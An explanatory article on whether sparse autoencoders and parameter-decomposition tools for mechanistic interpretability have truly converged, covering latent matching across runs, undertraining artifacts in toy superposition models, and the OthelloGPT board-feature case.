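# Convergence checks for interpretability tools before their outputs are trusted

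## What it means for a decomposition tool to have converged

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers usually start by breaking a network's internal activity into parts simple enough to describe one at a time. They do this with a decomposition tool, a second model trained to rewrite the network's weights or its activations (the lists of numbers that pass between its layers) as a combination of simpler parts. The most common such tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE's training can stop too early, use poor settings or produce different results each time, and the resulting parts may look clear yet reflect the SAE more than the network. Convergence checks are tests that researchers run on the tool before they rely on its output.

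### Why activations need decomposing

Neurons are the obvious parts of a network, and a few have one clear meaning, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers use to fetch web pages) and Korean text. A well-known neuron in a vision model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from knowing that one is active.

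One explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. Using these extra directions causes interference, so when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because they are then seldom active at the same time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to fit five features into two dimensions. When features were active often, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were sparse,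 it stored additional ones along overlapping directions.

Superposition rules out some older statistical methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, notes that principal component analysis, for example, can never return more directions than the space has dimensions. Superposition also makes it important to distinguish the units of an SAE, called latents, from the network's features, because a latent may not capture a feature. The review adds that nobody yet has a satisfying formal definition of a feature, so there is no agreed standard for judging a dictionary of latents.

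### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, turns it into a much longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds $x$ from it:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are learned matrices, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the direction latent $i$ uses for detection, and column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The columns of $W_{dec}$ form the dictionary. The run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents.

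Training adjusts the matrices to shrink the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the squared distance between the vector and its copy. That alone would not make $z$ sparse, and there are two common ways to enforce it. The older one lets $\sigma$ be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds an L1 penalty, the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$:

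$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The alternative is a TopK rule, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) adopted at OpenAI in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. The rule keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the autoencoder is trained on reconstruction loss alone. Two variants are BatchTopK, which applies the same cut across a whole batch so that some inputs can use more latents than others, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

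The L1 penalty is known to make activations too small, because it pushes every active latent towards zero, including those that should be active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage on a toy network by fixing which latents were active and re-fitting only their magnitudes. The magnitudes rose by 22.5% in the L1 SAE and changed by 0.05% in the TopK SAE.

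A few further terms recur in every case below. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. TopK sets it directly, while users of the L1 penalty have to reach it by adjusting $\lambda$. Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation vector $\bar{x}$:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

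A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy no better than the average scores 0. A latent is dead if it does not activate on any input in a long, stated window. The window differs between studies. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas Bricken and colleagues looked back over 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million activation vectors, before reviving a latent. An SAE has tied weights if its encoder matrix is the transpose of its decoder matrix, so that each latent detects and reconstructs along the same direction. With untied weights, the SAE learns the two matrices separately. Whether tied or untied weights are better is in dispute.

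### Three things "converged" can mean

In ordinary machine learning, a model has converged when its training loss stops falling. Gao and colleagues use the word this way, training until the loss settles to within a small tolerance. On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as the 0.6 power of the number of latents, so a sparse autoencoder ten times as wide needed about four times as many tokens.

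A flat loss curve is weak evidence of convergence on its own, because the loss can also level off when the training schedule has shrunk the learning rate (the size of each update) to almost nothing. Training for longer is a better check. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a study of toy networks, the loss reached its plateau before the learning rate reached its final value at step 20,000, and runs of up to 50,000 steps gave the same results. Repeating several settings with ten seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random starting point) changed the results too little to see in the plots.

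A decomposition tool has converged functionally when more training no longer changes its reconstruction and task scores. One such score measures how much worse the network predicts the next token when $x$ is replaced with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Another, sparse probing, tests whether a single latent can identify a known concept. In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of a latent from examples, and the score depends on how well the description predicts the latent's activity on new text. None of these scores is an overall measure of quality, as test loss is elsewhere. Bricken and colleagues looked for such a measure for some time and found nothing satisfactory. Their first candidate, based on total information, sometimes favoured SAEs with hundreds of active latents per input over much sparser ones.

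Feature convergence, the strictest sense, means that individual latents stop changing with more training and reappear in independent runs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish it from functional convergence and advise researchers to test for it whenever they study individual latents. That seems right, because a researcher who only needs a good compressed copy of the activations can accept latents that differ between runs, but one who cites a single latent as evidence that the network represents a concept needs that latent to be stable.

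### Why a flat loss can leave the latents unsettled

The SAE loss is non-convex: its landscape has more than one place where training can come to rest. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe its shape more exactly. Hold the encoder fixed and the loss is a single bowl in the decoder. Hold the decoder fixed, and also fix which features switch on which latents, and the loss is a single bowl in the encoder. Let everything move together and the guarantee is gone. (Their analysis uses an approximate loss that is accurate when features are so sparse that two rarely occur together.)

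They give an example with two features, pointing along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and an SAE with two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. The right answer is one latent per feature, with a loss of zero. But suppose latent 1 responds to both features and latent 2 is dead. The best single direction latent 1 can contribute is $(\tfrac{1}{2},\tfrac{1}{2})$, which gives each feature a squared error of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and a total loss of 1. No small change to latent 1 reduces the loss, and latent 2 receives no correction because it never activates, so the loss curve is flat. On a real network, where nobody knows the lowest reachable loss, this plateau would look like any other.

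A low loss doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features either. Tang and colleagues show that when an SAE has more latents than there are features, many different settings of the weights reach zero on their approximate loss, and some of these recover none of the true features. In one of their synthetic tests, the encoder directions missed all four known features, but the decoder directions had rotated to compensate, so the reconstruction stayed almost perfect. This problem is an old one in dictionary learning, the branch of statistics from which SAEs descend. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that many pairs of dictionary and activations can produce the same reconstruction, and that even with noiseless data the true dictionary can be recovered only under strong structural assumptions.

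### Matching the latents of two runs

To test whether features have converged, researchers compare the dictionaries from two runs. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary because shuffling them doesn't change what the SAE computes, so latent 1 in one run need not correspond to latent 1 in the other. Researchers therefore have to pair up the latents first, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

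Suppose run A and run B each learned three latents, with these cosine similarities between decoder directions:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B. A1 matches B1, and A2 and A3 both match B2, so B2 is counted twice and B3 is left unmatched.

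One-to-one matching rules that out. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing that uses every latent once and has the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.15. Pairing A3 with B2 instead would lower the total to 2.00.

The last step is to set a similarity threshold above which a matched pair counts as the same latent. At 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching finds all three latents of run A in run B, and Hungarian matching finds two. At 0.9, both find one. The measured reproducibility of these two dictionaries is therefore 100%, 67% or 33%, depending on the matching method and threshold, even though the network is the same.

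In practice the pairing rule matters less than this example suggests. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found essentially the same share of matched latents under both rules. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two rules produced almost completely overlapping sets of matched latents (0.978 on a scale where 1 is identical). The threshold matters more. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees between two directions, and 0.9 allows about 26. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of reproducible latents fell for every type of SAE they tested, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Percentages from papers with different thresholds are therefore not comparable, but rankings within each paper probably are.

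When the encoder and decoder weights are untied, each latent has two directions to compare. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if the encoder matching and the decoder matching select the same partner and both similarities reach 0.7. Dropping the similarity requirement gives a much looser standard, which Ghosh and colleagues call counterpart agreement. One pair that met the looser standard matched a latent for medical vocabulary with one for mathematical expressions and code.

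Even a near-perfect match of decoder directions doesn't show when the latent activates, because that depends on the encoder. Bal used a toy network whose features were known in advance and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some decoder direction was at least 0.90. In a deliberately poor SAE, 22 features passed, but for 17 of them the matching latent never activated when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, this happened for 2 of 22.

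### Three causes of a misleading result

Ghosh and colleagues set out conditions under which two SAEs trained on different amounts of data should end up with the same latents. Both runs must use the same objective and settings, and both must see enough data to represent the whole distribution. The optimisation must come close to the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. Agreement under these conditions doesn't show that the latents are correct, because two runs that share a bad setting can agree on the same wrong latents. Misleading results have three separate causes, and more training fixes only one of them.

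The first problem is too little training. This affects rare features most, because a latent can only learn from inputs on which its feature occurs. Bricken and colleagues' latents were typically active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about five times in 5 million training tokens, and about 8,000 times in the 8 billion they used. They report that more data made latents subjectively "sharper" and easier to interpret. The average loss hides this problem because rare features contribute almost nothing to it.

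A wrong setting is harder to notice because the loss can still be low. Bal trained TopK SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. With $k = 13$, the reconstruction loss was 0.00031 and the SAE recovered 11% of the features. With $k = 4$, the loss was about 34 times higher and the SAE recovered all of them. Thirteen active latents can rebuild an eight-dimensional vector from nearly any dictionary, so minimizing the loss does little to make the dictionary correct. Longer training would only optimize the same objective further. Such failures don't always come from one badly chosen setting. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), sparse reconstruction can favour splitting one feature across several latents, or merging several into one, even when the features that generated the data are known.

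The third cause is that the problem has no unique answer. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data would yield nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations, up to the order and sign of the latents. They treat this as a minimum requirement, since a method that gives different answers on different runs can't be reliably finding the true one. They also prove that a stable dictionary is not enough, because for some dictionaries there is always a second encoder that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents for some inputs. Two researchers could therefore use the same dictionary and disagree about which concepts are present in a sentence.

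Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether longer training removes this kind of ambiguity. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and counted the latents that reappeared in at most 5% of runs with other seeds. The share of such latents fell at first, as expected if some of the instability came from undertraining, then levelled off at about 8%. They suggest that when several features lie in one plane, there are many equally good ways to choose directions within it, so different runs end up with different ones. In a synthetic version of the problem, independent runs recovered the shared plane far more reliably than the individual features within it. They do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

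## Toy models: superposition that disappeared with longer training

Undertraining is easiest to catch in toy networks, because researchers design the data and can often work out the right answer in advance. In Bal's study, training of a toy network stopped too early, and its unfinished weights looked like a finding about how networks store features. This happened before Bal attached any SAE to the network, but the same mistake is possible when training an SAE.

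### Twenty features in twenty dimensions

Bal used the toy network that Elhage and colleagues introduced. It compresses an input $x$, with one entry per feature, into a vector $h$ and then tries to rebuild the input:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. Each entry of $x$ is zero with probability $s$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss weighted all features equally.

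To measure how much features share dimensions, Bal computed a score known as feature dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. If $W_i$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to every other column, only its own term remains and $D_i$ is 1. If two features of length 1 point in opposite directions, the denominator is 2 and each scores 0.5. Bal classed a feature as dedicated if it scored above 0.9 and as superposed if it scored between 0.1 and 0.9. Bal treated features below 0.1 as possibly dropped and also checked the length of their columns.

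The vector $h$ always had 20 dimensions. Bal varied the number of features (20, 40, 80 or 160) and the sparsity (seven levels from 0 to 0.99), and trained three seeds for each of the 28 combinations, or cells. The cells with 20 features served as a control. Twenty features can fit into 20 dimensions at right angles with zero loss, so a converged network should show no superposition at any sparsity.

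After 1,500 training steps, two of the control cells had superposed features, about 8% of them at sparsity 0.95 and about 82% at 0.99. Bal reran those cells for 8,000 steps, and every feature counted as dedicated in all three seeds, with a loss close to zero.

As with rare features in an SAE, the cause was a lack of examples. At sparsity 0.8 a feature appears in 20% of inputs, and at 0.99 in only 1%, so over the same number of steps it provides a twentieth of the training signal. Multiplying the number of steps by the share of inputs that contain the feature gives a rough measure of exposure, in full batches' worth of examples:

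| Sparsity | Inputs containing a given feature | Exposure after 1,500 steps | Features classed as superposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 300 | none |
| 0.95 | 5% | 75 | about 8% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 15 | about 82% |

Training every cell for the same number of steps therefore undertrains the sparse cells, where researchers expect superposition. Exposure shows which cells are at risk, but it doesn't predict how many steps they need. At sparsity 0.99, the result was clean after 8,000 steps, an exposure of 80. At sparsity 0.95, an exposure of 75 still left some features misclassified.

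Comparing losses between cells would not have revealed the problem. A present feature has an average squared value of $\tfrac{1}{3}$, so a network with 20 features that always outputs zeros has a loss of $20(1-s)/3$ at sparsity $s$. This loss is 1.33 at sparsity 0.8 and 0.067 at 0.99. A sparse cell that has learned nothing can therefore have a lower loss than a dense cell that has learned a lot.

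The control exposed the artifact because its correct answer was known. With 40 or more features, Bal found no dedicated features at any sparsity of 0.8 or above, as the theory of superposition predicts. An undertrained network in one of those cells would have given the expected result, so nobody would have had reason to rerun it. Other experiments can easily use the same check by including at least one cell whose answer follows from the design and training it with the same budget as the rest. Passing the check doesn't prove that the harder cells have converged, so those still need longer runs for comparison.

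A control also misses errors that push its scores towards the correct value. Bal's corrected table still lists every feature as dedicated at zero sparsity, even with 160 features, which is impossible because at most 20 can be perpendicular in 20 dimensions. The cause is probably Bal's formula, which does not scale $W_i$ to length 1 in the denominator as Elhage and colleagues do, so a feature that the network has almost dropped can score 1. Bal gives an example of this, but checked column lengths only for features that scored below 0.1. The control results are still reliable, because the loss can approach zero only if the network stores all 20 features, but the low-sparsity results for larger numbers of features are unreliable.

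The formula also matters at the other end of the table, with 160 features and sparsity 0.99. Every feature there scored about 0.08, which suggested that the network had dropped them all. But their columns were long (mean squared length 1.40), and Bal concluded that each feature overlapped slightly with very many others, which the paper calls diffuse sharing. Elhage and colleagues' formula would give a score of about 0.11, just inside the superposed range. Bal describes the loss in this cell, 0.136, as low, but it is about a quarter of the loss from outputting all zeros.

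### A failure that more training did not fix

Longer training does not always fix a bad result. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on synthetic data with known features. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly but missed nearly all of the features. The experiment came from an open problem in a research agenda called MAIS. The problem is to determine when an SAE recovers a known dictionary and when it merges features that occur together.

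Plascencia generated 64-dimensional vectors from 256 features, each with a random direction. A feature was normally active in one sample out of 32, so about eight were active at a time. In some configurations, Plascencia paired features so that one, the child, could be active only when the other, its parent, was. This made the child active in one sample out of 1,024. The SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty, with untied weights. The full plan has 165 configurations, which vary the share of paired features, the strength of the penalty and the number of latents (128, 256 or 512). Plascencia ran ten of these exactly as the plan specified, with 20 seeds each. Each of the 200 SAEs trained for 200,000 updates, and every update used all 262,144 training samples.

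An SAE counted as recovering the dictionary if each of the 256 features had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of the 200 SAEs did. The median feature's closest latent had an average cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the cell. The average reconstruction loss was never above 0.0056, roughly a thousandth of the loss from outputting zeros. The SAEs did not merge features either, although the MAIS agenda proves that merging is the best solution in a simpler case with two features. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

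The paper's conclusion that no latent came close to any true feature is too strong. In 44 of the 200 runs, at least one feature had a match, and there were 215 matches in total out of a possible 51,200.

Training length is an unlikely explanation. Plascencia took the cell with the highest median cosine and continued its 20 runs to 400,000 updates. The median rose from 0.727 to 0.729. At that pace it would need well over ten million more updates to reach 0.95. Ordinary training on small batches reached a similar plateau, 0.739, within about 60,000 steps and then stayed there for another 140,000. Because this was about 64 times faster, Plascencia used it to cover all 165 cells, and found no full recovery in 3,300 runs. (In 1,100 of them recovery was impossible, because 128 latents cannot match 256 features.)

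Rarity, which caused Bal's artifact, can't account for the result either, because in the cell without any pairs every feature was active in one sample out of 32, and the SAEs still matched essentially none of them. Some doubt remains because Plascencia doubled the training in only one cell. Across the 200 runs, the loss was still changing slightly, by up to 1.5% over the last 4,000 updates.

The density of the activations suggests a different cause. The share of latents that were active was 9.9 to 27.9 times the share of active features. In all ten cells, an average of at least 75 latents were active, more than the 64 dimensions of the data. With that many, an SAE can rebuild a vector from a largely wrong dictionary, as Bal's SAE with $k = 13$ did in eight dimensions. (Plascencia counted any activation above $10^{-8}$, so some of these may be negligible.) Raising the L1 penalty did not solve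 the problem within the range tested. Of five values, 0.003 gave the closest matches, while 0.01 gave worse matches and denser activations. The plan does not include a larger penalty or a TopK SAE.

The experiment would be more convincing with a control like Bal's. Plascencia tested the scoring code on hand-built dictionaries, but every training cell has four times as many features as dimensions. An easy cell, such as 64 perpendicular features in 64 dimensions, would show whether the same training procedure works on a problem it should be able to solve.

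### Splitting weights instead of activations

Settings matter at least as much for parameter decomposition. These methods try to write a network's weights as a sum of components so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Each component is a candidate mechanism, meaning one step of the network's computation. As with SAEs, researchers first test these methods on toy networks whose mechanisms they believe they know.

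Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. It learns components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each as large as the whole network. For every input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then keeps only the components with the highest estimates. Training minimizes a combined loss:

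$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|\theta - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2 + \beta\, D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_{\text{top-}k}(x)\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{simple}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, and the first term makes the components add up to $\theta$. The middle term measures the distance $D$ between the original output and the output from the selected components alone. The last term penalizes components that involve more directions or layers than necessary. The user has to choose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $k$, where $k$ is the average number of components to keep per input.

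Five months later, three of the same researchers published a replacement. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form $u_c v_c^\top$, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Their method, SPD, has no $k$. Instead, a small network predicts the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

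$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount, and the network's output should stay the same either way. A penalty pushes the importance values towards zero, and the user has to choose its strength.

Both teams tested their methods on toy networks of the kind Bal used, where each column of $W$ should be one mechanism. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each column and its best match, followed by the ratio of their lengths. Both should be 1. Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the network.

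| Toy network | APD: cosine, length ratio | SPD: cosine, length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | 1.000, 1.031 |

Braun and colleagues say that APD often needed extensive tuning to find the correct solution. It worked on the smallest network only after they changed how they calculated the estimates, and that change did not help elsewhere. They also built a network by hand to compute four trigonometric functions, each with its own neurons. Small changes in APD's settings led to very different decompositions of this network. The example they show is imperfect, even though they describe it as cherry-picked from many runs.

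More training would not have helped much, because the number of steps and the learning rate schedule had little effect on the results. The weights of the loss terms mattered most, and $k$ somewhat less. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute more of the problem to $k$, which they say a user would not normally know in advance for a realistic network.

$k$ can be hard to set even when the data are fully known. One toy network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and each input feature is present 1% of the time, so an input uses one function on average. Setting $k = 1$ matches that average, but some batches contain more active features than it allows for, which makes APD more likely to pack two functions into one component. Braun and colleagues therefore used $k = 1.28$, but APD then spread some functions over several components. Restricting the components to one direction per layer nearly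 removed the problem in a two-layer version of the network.

The two methods also disagree about this network. APD split the network's output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that are all active together, which amounts to a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right and that APD's result came from a poor choice of $k$. But they say they were originally unsure what the correct answer was for this matrix, so it was not a known-answer test like Bal's control. SPD's answer also depends on its settings. When the penalty on importance is too strong, SPD splits the output matrix into about one subcomponent per function, much as APD did. However, the reconstruction error then rises and the importance values fall well below 1, even for subcomponents that the network needs, which counts against that split.

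SPD is therefore less sensitive than APD, but its results still varied with the seed in networks with two or three layers. On the simple superposition networks, they were consistent across seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting a known mechanism as a useful check for networks with unknown mechanisms. A researcher could add an identity matrix to a layer of a language model and choose settings under which SPD recovers it as one mechanism. This would apply Bal's kind of control to a real network, although recovering an inserted mechanism doesn't guarantee that SPD will recover the ones the network learned.

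### Parameter decomposition on language models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to transformers. Their toy transformer had to find the earlier occurrence of a special token and output the token that followed it. SPD recovered the expected two-step mechanism, with one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth. The decomposed model's outputs matched the original's almost exactly. Its attention patterns matched closely in the second layer (a divergence of 0.002) but not in the first (0.385), so similar outputs did not guarantee similar internal behaviour. Christensen and Smith note that establishing the true mechanisms is difficult even for toy transformers.

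Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and one about Tiger Woods. With so little data, most components go unused, and training can write a new, smaller computation into them that the original network never performs. To make this harder, they added a loss computed with only some of the layers replaced at a time.

In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues introduced a stricter version of SPD's own test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They pointed out that nobody using SPD had measured whether the output holds up when an adversary chooses which unimportant subcomponents to weaken. Random choices can easily miss the most damaging combination, so their method, VPD, searches for damaging combinations during training. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and reported subcomponents that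 are easy to interpret and less prone to splitting than the parts found by activation-based tools.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, got much worse results from VPD on larger models. They gave a language model four text examples that activate one component and a fifth from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On GPT-2 small, the success rate was 37% with VPD's components and 68% with components from their own method, ASPD. The rates were 20% and 62% on Gemma-2-2B, and 22% and 57% on Qwen-3-8B. Deleting VPD components to suppress a chosen feature was no more precise than deleting components at random.

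These results come from the developers of a rival method, who decomposed a single weight matrix in each model. The earlier methods depended heavily on their settings, so VPD may have failed either because it does not scale or because it needed different settings. Cao and colleagues tried a stricter rule for when a component counts as active, which left the scores on the two larger models near chance, and an extra training loss, which raised them only to 25% and 24%. To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could insert a known mechanism into Gemma or Qwen and test whether any setting of VPD recovers it.

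## OthelloGPT: 9 board features found, then 33, out of 180

Networks trained on board games are a middle case between toy networks and full language models. Nobody designs their features, but the rules determine the state of the board after every move, so researchers know many facts that such a network probably represents. In 2024 Robert Huben, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Robert_AIZI, used OthelloGPT to test whether an SAE would find 180 board features that other methods had already found. It found 9. Readers suggested that he had trained the SAE too little, on the wrong layer and with the wrong constraint on its weights, and he soon raised the figure to 33.

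### Where the 180 features come from

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that receives only the list of moves and predicts a legal next move. Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and trained it on 20 million random games. About 0.01% of its predictions were illegal. Huben trained a new model with the same architecture (eight layers and 512-dimensional activations) on 640,000 games, and about 5% of its predictions were illegal.

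Huben then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to detect a property from the activations. The probes covered three possible states for each of the 64 squares (empty, holding a disc of the player to move, or holding an opponent's disc), which makes 192 features. Huben scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random position with the property higher than a random position without it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The probes scored above 0.9 on every feature except the 12 for the four central squares, which left 180 targets for the SAE.

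The targets have an expected answer, as Bal's control cells do, but the expectation is weaker. Bal's answer followed from the design of the network, whereas a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. The network may not store each square as a separate feature.

### What the first SAE found

The SAE had 1,024 latents and read the activations at layer 6. It used ReLU and an L1 penalty, with tied weights and no decoder bias ($b_{dec}$). Huben trained it on 52 positions from each of 100,000 games, passing through the data four times. That is 5.2 million activation vectors per pass and 20.8 million training examples in total. A few of the vectors were duplicates because random games often share their first moves. After training, an average input activated 12% of the latents (about 122), and the SAE left 17% of the variance unexplained.

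Nine of this SAE's latents scored above 0.9, and each detected whether a particular square was empty. This is easy to compute, because a square outside the centre is empty until its move appears in the list. None of the nine therefore requires keeping track of captured discs. The best latent for the owner of a disc scored 0.86, for a corner square, where a disc can never change colour. Away from the corners, the best score for ownership was 0.828.

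### Checks that the SAE passed

Only 0.2% of the latents, about two of the 1,024, were dead on the test data. By that measure the SAE looked healthy.

Huben also trained ten SAEs with different starting weights and data orders, and recorded which squares had a latent above 0.9 in each. The same regions kept appearing, mainly the corners and the ring of squares around the centre. This suggests that some squares are easier for an SAE to learn than others. But all ten runs used tied weights and the same layer, penalty and 100,000 games, so they could share a mistake. The comparison is also looser than latent matching, because two SAEs can both have a good latent for a square without learning the same direction.

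Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) give a related warning in *From States to Dynamics*, writing of their own Othello data that "a different seed is not a replication." Changing the random seed replaces about 80% of the games, but the new ones come from the same small slice of the collection.

A standard check is to measure how well the network performs with the SAE's output in place of the real activations. When a reader asked about this, Huben replied that it was untested. The 17% of variance that the SAE left unexplained could be noise or information that the network needs, so that figure alone doesn't show how well the network would perform.

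### The sparsity-reconstruction frontier

The argument that the SAE was undertrained came from a plot of sparsity against reconstruction. Every SAE trades one for the other, since a stronger sparsity penalty leaves fewer latents active and more variance unexplained. The SAEs in the plot have the same width but different penalties, and each is one point. The horizontal axis is L0 and the vertical axis is the unexplained variance $U = 1 - EV$, both on logarithmic scales. The lower-left edge of the points is the sparsity-reconstruction frontier, the best reconstruction reached so far at each level of sparsity.

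One commenter expected these points to form a straight line, which on logarithmic axes means a power law:

$$U \approx c\,L_0^{-a}$$

Each doubling of L0 then reduces $U$ by the same factor. If going from 30 to 60 active latents lowers $U$ from 20% to 16%, going from 60 to 120 should lower it to 12.8%.

Training the SAEs for longer tests whether they were undertrained. If they had already converged, their points would stay on the same line. A longer run that leaves less variance unexplained at the same L0 falls below that line, which shows that the line was not the real frontier.

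Huben had chosen the penalty by comparing SAEs trained for one epoch, then trained the final SAE for four. The final SAE was beyond the frontier of the one-epoch runs, which Huben attributed to the extra epochs. The commenter concluded that the SAEs could be substantially undertrained and thought 10 or 100 times as much data would be reasonable.

The plot shows only that one epoch was too short. Four epochs may also have been too short, but that is an extrapolation, and checking it would take a longer run. The choice of penalty is suspect either way, because the value that looks best after one epoch may not be best after four.

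The plot also doesn't distinguish between more passes through the same data and new data. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that, with language models, once an SAE has seen enough distinct activations, repeating them works about as well as adding new ones. It is unknown whether 5 million activations are enough for OthelloGPT.

A shortage of examples, which caused Bal's artifact, is unlikely to be the cause here. Every square is always in exactly one of three states, so the average board feature is present in a third of all positions, or about 1.7 million times in Huben's data. If the SAE was undertrained, it probably needed more updates, not more examples of each square.

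A point that has stopped moving shows functional convergence at most, because neither axis depends on what the latents represent. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that their board-game SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on a similar plot, which used the network's prediction loss instead of unexplained variance. But the wider SAEs captured the board better.

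### From 9 to 33

Readers also objected that tied weights and the missing decoder bias probably made the SAE worse, and they questioned the choice of layer. Layers near OthelloGPT's output mainly have to compute which moves are legal, so individual squares may matter less there than in the middle layers, even though probes recover the board state more accurately from deeper layers.

Huben tried both changes. An SAE at layer 3 had up to 30 latents above 0.9. This SAE presumably had tied weights, because Huben seems to have posted the result before agreeing to try untied ones. Untied weights gave a small improvement, mostly in layers 2 to 4, according to a later comment. An edit to the report then changed the headline figure to 33 out of 180.

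| SAE | Layer | Weights | Latents above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | tied | 9 |
| Earlier layer | 3 | tied (inferred) | up to 30 |
| Corrected figure | earlier than 6 | untied | 33 |
| Rerun by another researcher, June 2024 | 3 | untied, with decoder bias | 35 |

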